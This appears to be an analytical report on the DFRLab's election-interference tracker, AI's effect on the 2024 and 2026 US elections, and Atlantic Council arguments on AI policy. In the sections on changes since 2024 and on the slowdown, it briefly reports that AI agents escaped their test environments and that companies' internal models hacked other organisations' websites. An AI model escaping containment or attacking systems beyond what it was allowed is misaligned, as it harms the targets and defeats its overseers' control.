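The lab's other large project on the 2024 election was the Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker (FIAT), a public database that went online on 23 October. It records allegations of foreign interference, which are not necessarily proven.

DFRLab (2024) included a case only if the alleged interference was mainly digital, relevant to the 2024 election, and new. It defined interference as coercive, corrupting, deceptive or clandestine activity, which excluded lobbying and the everyday output of state media. A claim could count as new because of who made it, and an allegation by a current or former president qualified regardless of the evidence.

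Each case received two ratings. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo designed in 2020, measures how far an operation has spread:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The content stayed on one platform, within the community where it began |
| 2 | It spread further on one platform, or appeared on several without spreading |
| 3 | It spread on several platforms but did not reach mainstream media |
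| 4 | Mainstream media reported it |
| 5 | A celebrity amplified or endorsed it |
| 6 | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence |

The Attribution Score rates the allegation itself. Researchers go through eighteen statements and give a point for each one that applies:

- **Credibility (5 points):** the source has no direct financial interest in the finding, has varied and transparent funding, does not strongly endorse an ideology, has no link to a campaign, and has not previously spread false information.
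- **Objectivity (3 points):** the wording is neutral, the headline is accurate, and the text separates fact from argument.
- **Evidence (5 points):** the source explains the methods used, puts the operation's reach in context, names those responsible, explains their goal, and has information that only it could obtain.
- **Transparency (5 points):** the source shares its data or archived links, explains its method, and admits limitations. Others can repeat the work from public evidence, and a third party has confirmed the finding.

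DFRLab's *What to expect from foreign threat actors following the 2024 US election* (2024) describes a fake video that appeared to show someone destroying postal ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. US agencies investigated it and blamed Russian actors. The video shows how the ratings might work, although the scoring here is not the lab's own. The agencies' statement would earn evidence points for naming those responsible and explaining their goal, but would lose transparency points if outsiders could not check the underlying intelligence. The video might reach category six because the government acted on it, even if few voters believed it.

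The score therefore measures how well someone has supported and presented a claim, not the probability that it is true. Every statement counts equally, so an accurate headline adds as much to the score as independent confirmation. The transparency points also favour open-source research, which is the lab's own method.

FIAT had more than 40 cases at launch. Nearly half came from US government statements or actions, and about half involved fake social media accounts. DFRLab's *a look back at 2024* (2025) puts the total at more than 75 by January 2025. DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) reports that the 2020 version started with 65 cases involving 17 countries. These totals depend on how many allegations people made and when the lab counted them, so they do not show whether interference grew.

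The 2020 tracker also estimated how much attention each allegation received on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. The lab dropped this measure in 2024 because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking posts, and other platforms had restricted access to their data. The lab instead counted daily posts on X about Russian, Chinese and Iranian interference, but these totals give little information about any single allegation.

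The lab described several cases that involved AI, but neither the launch article nor the lab's review of the year counted how many there were. Millions of people saw an AI-generated video in which a man falsely accused Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, of sexual abuse. US intelligence officials attributed the video to Russian actors. An Iranian operation called Storm-2035 used language models to fill supposed news sites with false and plagiarised stories aimed at both parties.

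### Did AI change the 2024 elections?

The lab's leaders gave their assessment on election day in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about foreign meddling in the US election* (2024). Emerson Brooking said the volume of foreign interference had already passed that of 2016 and 2020, but Graham Brookie said it did not appear to have significantly changed Americans' opinions or behaviour. Brooking considered the falsehoods that Americans spread among themselves more dangerous than foreign interference.

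Brookie also saw a "high likelihood" that foreign actors would try to mobilise Americans for protests or violence after the vote. He expected a disputed result, but Harris conceded the next day. Officials avoided a repeat of the unrest that followed the 2020 election, which an election specialist credited to government warnings and quick attributions, according to Axios' *Measuring disinformation in elections is becoming outdated* (2024). Some of the interference on election day did not need AI. MPR News (2024) reported that hoax bomb threats, many apparently from Russian email domains, reached polling places in several states.

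In January 2025 the lab concluded that predictions about AI undermining elections had been "overstated". It had seen cases in Europe, South Africa and Brazil, but they "didn't move the needle". Other researchers found much the same. By May 2024, Britain's Alan Turing Institute had studied more than 100 national elections and found AI interference in 19, with no clear sign that it had changed the results, according to GovTech. But the institute compared results with opinion polls, which are too imprecise to rule out a small effect in a close race. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that AI had done little to change minds but had helped to entrench partisan beliefs, according to Axios.

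The best explanation for these findings is that political persuasion is difficult with or without AI, as Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal impact.

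This supports Jackson and Conroy's argument that cheaper messages do not necessarily win more votes. But Jackson and Conroy feared that AI would deepen distrust, whereas Simon and Altay think the focus on AI distracts from larger threats such as voter disenfranchisement and intimidation of election officials. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also cites a review of studies with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That scepticism could add to the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss a real photograph as fake, although the review did not test claims about AI.

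### What has changed since 2024

Jackson and Conroy wrote that AI models did not seem to offer much advantage over existing tools for finding or exploiting software flaws. That is no longer true. Toluse Olorunnipa wrote in *The Atlantic*, in a passage reproduced in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), that AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. The attacks were not on election systems, but one of the lab's interviewees had warned in January 2024 that cyberattacks were getting too little attention, and that warning has held up better than Jackson and Conroy's assessment.

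Public confidence can suffer even without an attack. In July 2026, Trump warned in a televised address that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack but gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* Jackson and Conroy had cautioned that unproven claims of hacking could themselves be disruptive.

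Their evidence on persuasion is also old. They cited a study in which headlines written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, did slightly worse than human ones unless a person edited the model's output. They acknowledged that newer models might do better. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections, which a headline or an advertisement cannot. In experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, conversations with a chatbot moved Trump supporters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and shifted opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points.

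Those participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but campaigns still have to persuade voters to do so, and some are now trying. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse.

Distribution may also be less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented journalists, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes a researcher who said that some legitimate outlets published them. This fits Jackson and Conroy's concern about weak local media, but it also shows that AI-written text can reach readers through publications they already trust.

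On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Jackson and Conroy had noted that chatbots gave unreliable information about voting, but did not discuss that chatbots might repeat a foreign operation's claims as fact.

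### The 2026 midterms

Americans also made and paid for AI content during the midterms. Months before the Russia-linked video, a Republican group spent six figures on an ad campaign with a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). *The New York Times* found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated influencers who promoted Trump, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Hsu, who wrote the *Times* story, reported that contractors were selling such avatars in bulk at falling prices. The lab's experts expected something close to this in 2024.

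Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that Russia, China and Iran were active online and had used AI to plan propaganda campaigns elsewhere. Officials could not say whether the three countries were using those planning methods against the midterms.

The US government was also less prepared to respond. On election day in 2024, Brookie had praised three federal departments for their action against Russian operations, calling it the largest of its kind before an election. Between January and August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut more than 500 staff, about 30% of its workforce, according to the Brennan Center. Sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening before the midterms.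 Quick official warnings may have helped to contain the damage in 2024, so AI's limited effect that year is only a partial guide to later elections.

The lab said little about any of this. In late November 2026, its elections page listed work from the previous twelve months on Armenia, Bulgaria, Moldova and other places, but nothing on the midterms. In early November, none of the ten newest items on the Atlantic Council's page for the lab was about the midterms either. Neither page includes a statement by Brookie on AI and the midterms, though he may have spoken to the press about them.

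It is unclear why FIAT has no midterm edition. The lab built it for the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024, so the lack of one does not necessarily mean that the lab is doing less work on American elections. Its report on interference in the New York mayoral race also shows that it had not stopped studying them. But it had covered the 2024 campaign as it happened, and most of the election research it published in 2026 was about Russia's neighbours.

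## What do the lab and its leaders argue about AI policy?

The leaders of ACtech, the Atlantic Council's group of technology programmes, write more about AI policy than the lab's investigators do. Graham Brookie and Tess deBlanc-Knowles want the United States to lead the world in AI, and they argue that safety measures and public trust would help it do so. This position became harder to maintain in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Most of this writing is signed commentary, which gives the author's view rather than the lab's.

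### Chip sales to China

In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell its H200 chips to approved buyers in China. Export controls had previously prevented such sales, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025).

That month deBlanc-Knowles, who works for ACtech as a whole, published an article against exporting advanced chips to China. According to the DFRLab's summary, she argues that letting Chinese companies buy high-end chips could erode the American lead in total computing power. Her argument assumes that computing power strongly affects who leads in AI, and that China can't soon get equally good chips elsewhere.

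The White House hoped that countries that bought American chips would keep using American software. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that this strategy was borrowed from 5G mobile networks and is based on a misunderstanding of how AI works.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* raises the more serious objection that cutting off American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively, which will weaken US leadership. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more limited point that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

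DeBlanc-Knowles and Brookings could both be right. A ban might protect the American lead for a few years and also speed up the rise of a Chinese rival to Nvidia. The choice then depends on how much those few years matter. People who expect AI to change warfare or cybersecurity soon have more reason to accept a stronger Chinese rival later.

### Public trust and the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or in autonomous weapons. The Trump administration wanted AI to be available for "all lawful uses". When the talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

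In the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026), DeBlanc-Knowles used the dispute to argue that Americans distrust AI so much that their opposition could hold the country back. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 60% of Americans said they distrusted AI somewhat or fully. 39% saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 75–80% in China, Indonesia and Thailand.

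She also pointed to political opposition. By the time she wrote in March 2026, state legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills that year. Local opponents had blocked twenty data centre projects, worth $98 billion, in one quarter of 2025. When OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% overnight.

The blocked data centres are her best evidence, because opposition stopped those projects. The uninstall figure means little without the number of people who normally delete the app in a day. Distrust doesn't always keep people from using AI. In another Gallup survey, more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 said they used it daily or weekly, even as they became less hopeful about it.

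DeBlanc-Knowles concluded that officials and companies should treat public scepticism as "a signal to be heeded". She warned that political polarisation could otherwise cause "a self-imposed slowdown". Her argument for restraint is therefore partly about competitiveness. In her view, the country needs rules because it will not get the full benefit of AI without public support.

Tsiphorah Fried argues in an essay for the Hudson Institute that the dispute is mainly about who controls critical military capabilities that private companies develop and run, not where to draw ethical lines. If a supplier can withdraw its support during a crisis, the armed forces may see it as a risk to their operations. Polls can't settle this issue, because voters might share Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and still not want a company to enforce the limits.

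### The Commission on AI

The Atlantic Council Commission on AI combined the arguments about trust and competition. It worked from October 2025 to June 2026 and published its findings in *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026). Brookie was the Commission's executive director, edited the report with deBlanc-Knowles and Raul Brens Jr., and co-wrote three of its ten chapters. The GeoTech Center, another ACtech programme, released the report, and most of its authors worked outside the lab.

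Thirteen of the nineteen commissioners came from technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Three more, including Brookie, worked for the Council. No commissioner represented a university, although the report describes the group as leaders from government, industry and academia. At the launch, the Council said the companies involved made up about a quarter of the US stock market (*How the US and allies can win the AI era*).

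The Council says that its donors must leave it in control of its conclusions, and that nobody should attribute the findings to any one commissioner. Even so, many of the commissioners' employers would gain from the recommendations on research funding, energy and wider use of AI. The main recommendations are:

- Double federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reaches $32 billion. All federal funding for AI research has levelled off at about $3.3 billion a year.
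- Properly fund the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.
- Create lasting federal rules on AI that take account of different levels of risk and cover data, transparency and the reporting of incidents.
- Use "calibrated" export controls, make more hardware at home, modernise the electricity grid and reform the permit process for energy projects.
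- Train workers to use AI and reform immigration to attract foreign talent.
- Build an "allied AI stack" with partner countries, meaning compatible technology at every level from chips to applications.
- Set up a national scorecard to measure American competitiveness in AI.

The research funding targets had been proposed before. The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where deBlanc-Knowles used to work. The task force she later co-chaired had recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the research resource, or about $430 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million it was getting.

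The Commission also wanted the government to use its power as a customer. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI as of April 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to the report's chapter *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026). Better purchasing rules could therefore affect many AI systems even if Congress passed no general AI law.

Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles argued that leading in AI depends as much on spreading it through the economy as on having the best model. Adoption is uneven, with 38% of businesses in the information sector using AI, compared with 13% in manufacturing and 8% in transportation. China aims for 70% adoption across its economy by 2027.

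Some of the evidence for Chinese gains is weaker than it looks. In the innovation chapter, deBlanc-Knowles and Ryan Pan write that Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2% to 30% of global AI use during 2025. But their data cover only OpenRouter, a platform that developers use to reach many different models.

Critics also question whether the relationship with China should be described as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the idea may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it crowds out useful policy and undermines international cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview with a fellow at the Asia Society, also considers whether it makes sense to think of AI as a race. The Commission called for international cooperation on AI safety, but it mainly treated China as a competitor.

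The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further and accuses Washington think tanks of uncritically supporting US restrictions on China's AI industry. That accusation fits the Commission poorly, since it wanted only "calibrated" controls and included two companies that make the chips.

A more practical problem for the plan for an allied stack is that allies have less reason to rely on American technology if Washington can suddenly cut them off. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Brookings fellow Kerry (2026) points out that the administration wanted to export American AI but told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models. Kerry also sees growing frustration abroad with American technology companies and the US government.

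### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. The companies paused training on new models but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development.

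The heads of the companies joined them in September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said development needed to slow down. But each company feared falling behind if it slowed alone, so their proposals depended on joint action and, to some extent, government regulation.

Brookie was among the Council experts who contributed to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (14 September 2026). The article assesses the companies' commitments, the state of the technology and the danger to humanity.

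Frederick Kempe, the Council's president and a member of the Commission, also responded that day. In his Atlantic Council column *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), he wrote that the threat from the most advanced AI must top the agenda at the two leaders' meeting. In a June column for the Council, he had called AI's advance "inevitable" and asked who would guide it. The two columns are compatible, but the later one puts much more weight on the danger.

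In the Commission's report, Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles had already argued that American leadership in AI can be consistent with caution. New models could make cyberattacks much more dangerous, and they said an American lead gives governments, companies and allies time to improve their defences.

The American lead helps only if someone uses the time it provides to improve defences. American companies that slow down to let defences catch up will lose some of their lead, while companies that race to keep it will produce new models that defenders must also prepare for. According to the innovation chapter, the gap with competitors is narrowing, which leaves defenders less time.

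The report also argues that safety directly supports leadership, because a major failure could set the industry back by years and people may refuse to adopt systems they distrust. This is a good reason to test models and report incidents, which companies can do while they continue to develop AI. It is a weaker reason to delay a powerful model, because a rival might then build it first.

The Commission's emphasis on adoption could make a slowdown in developing new models less harmful to a country, because the country can still gain from wider use of existing ones. But Brookie and deBlanc-Knowles did not propose giving up the lead in new models.

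An agreement with China would reduce the conflict further, because both countries could slow down together. In the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), the lab's Kenton Thibaut advised against relying on the two leaders to act but also against ruling it out. Fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting, which gave them a reason to discuss limits.

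The governments had started with a much narrower aim. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks would focus on keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. Both countries can do this without giving up any advantage over each other. A slowdown is harder to agree on because it could preserve the current ranking.

The legal scholar Peter Salib makes this objection in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026). He argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Chinese experts had expressed similar suspicions in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, saying that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

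Other Americans opposed a halt for the opposite reason. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge to China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests a smaller first step, in which the two governments would define urgent safety concerns and share research. That would be easier to accept than a limit on development, but it wouldn't slow development by itself.

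### Safety institutes, European rules and Russia

In July 2026 Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Democracy + Tech Initiative, argued that countries should build regional bodies for AI safety instead of isolated national ones. A regional body could let countries share specialists and computing power that few of them can afford alone.

Britain and the United States have concentrated on national institutes. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security. The United States also renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to an Atlantic Council article.

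Unlike Komaitis, the Commission wanted the United States to lead on safety standards through a national agency and international standards organisations. National institutes already share methods through a British-led international network, and the American centre had done more than forty evaluations of advanced models by June 2026. A regional body elsewhere would need similar access to the models, which American companies might be less willing to give it.

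Mark Scott, a former chief technology correspondent at *Politico*, works on European digital rules. When he joined, the Atlantic Council said he would study the EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and other risks on online platforms, and its Digital Markets Act, which aims to keep the largest platforms from abusing their power. Neither law is mainly about AI, but his job also covers AI governance. He hopes to make technology companies more transparent and accountable, and to help countries write digital policies that promote democratic values.

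Scott also co-wrote the Commission's chapter on allies. US Vice President JD Vance expressed a rival view at a 2025 AI summit in Paris, saying that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". If the US government keeps to that view, the United States and Europe will find it harder to agree on the shared standards an allied stack needs.

In September 2026 the lab's Eto Buziashvili wrote about Russia's "sovereign AI", a term that generally means AI a country develops and controls itself so that it depends less on foreign suppliers. In the Commission's introduction, Brookie and Coley Felt argued that Russia and China want to use AI to keep control at home and extend their influence abroad. But pursuing sovereign AI is not in itself evidence of such aims. Kerry reports that other countries also have growing ambitions for AI sovereignty, and an American ally might want its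 own models for the same reason it wants its own energy supply.

### Influence on law and policy

There is little evidence that any of these arguments has changed law or policy. The Commission had the clearest access to lawmakers. Its honorary co-chairs were two Republicans, Senator Todd Young and Representative Jay Obernolte, and two Democrats, Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Suzan DelBene. But an honorary role doesn't commit them to the recommendations, and no known bill or executive order credits the report.

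When deBlanc-Knowles published her article, the government was moving away from restrictions on chip exports, but Congress later showed more interest in them. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills, and lawmakers were also considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people from illegally diverting American chips to China, according to Chatham House. These bills are consistent with her concerns, but no known evidence connects them to her work. There is also no known case of a government acting on what Komaitis, Scott, Thibaut or Buziashvili wrote about AI.

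By early October Trump had announced an AI accord that he called "morally binding". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that it lets AI companies define their own oversight. The accord falls well short of the federal framework that Brookie's commission had recommended four months earlier.
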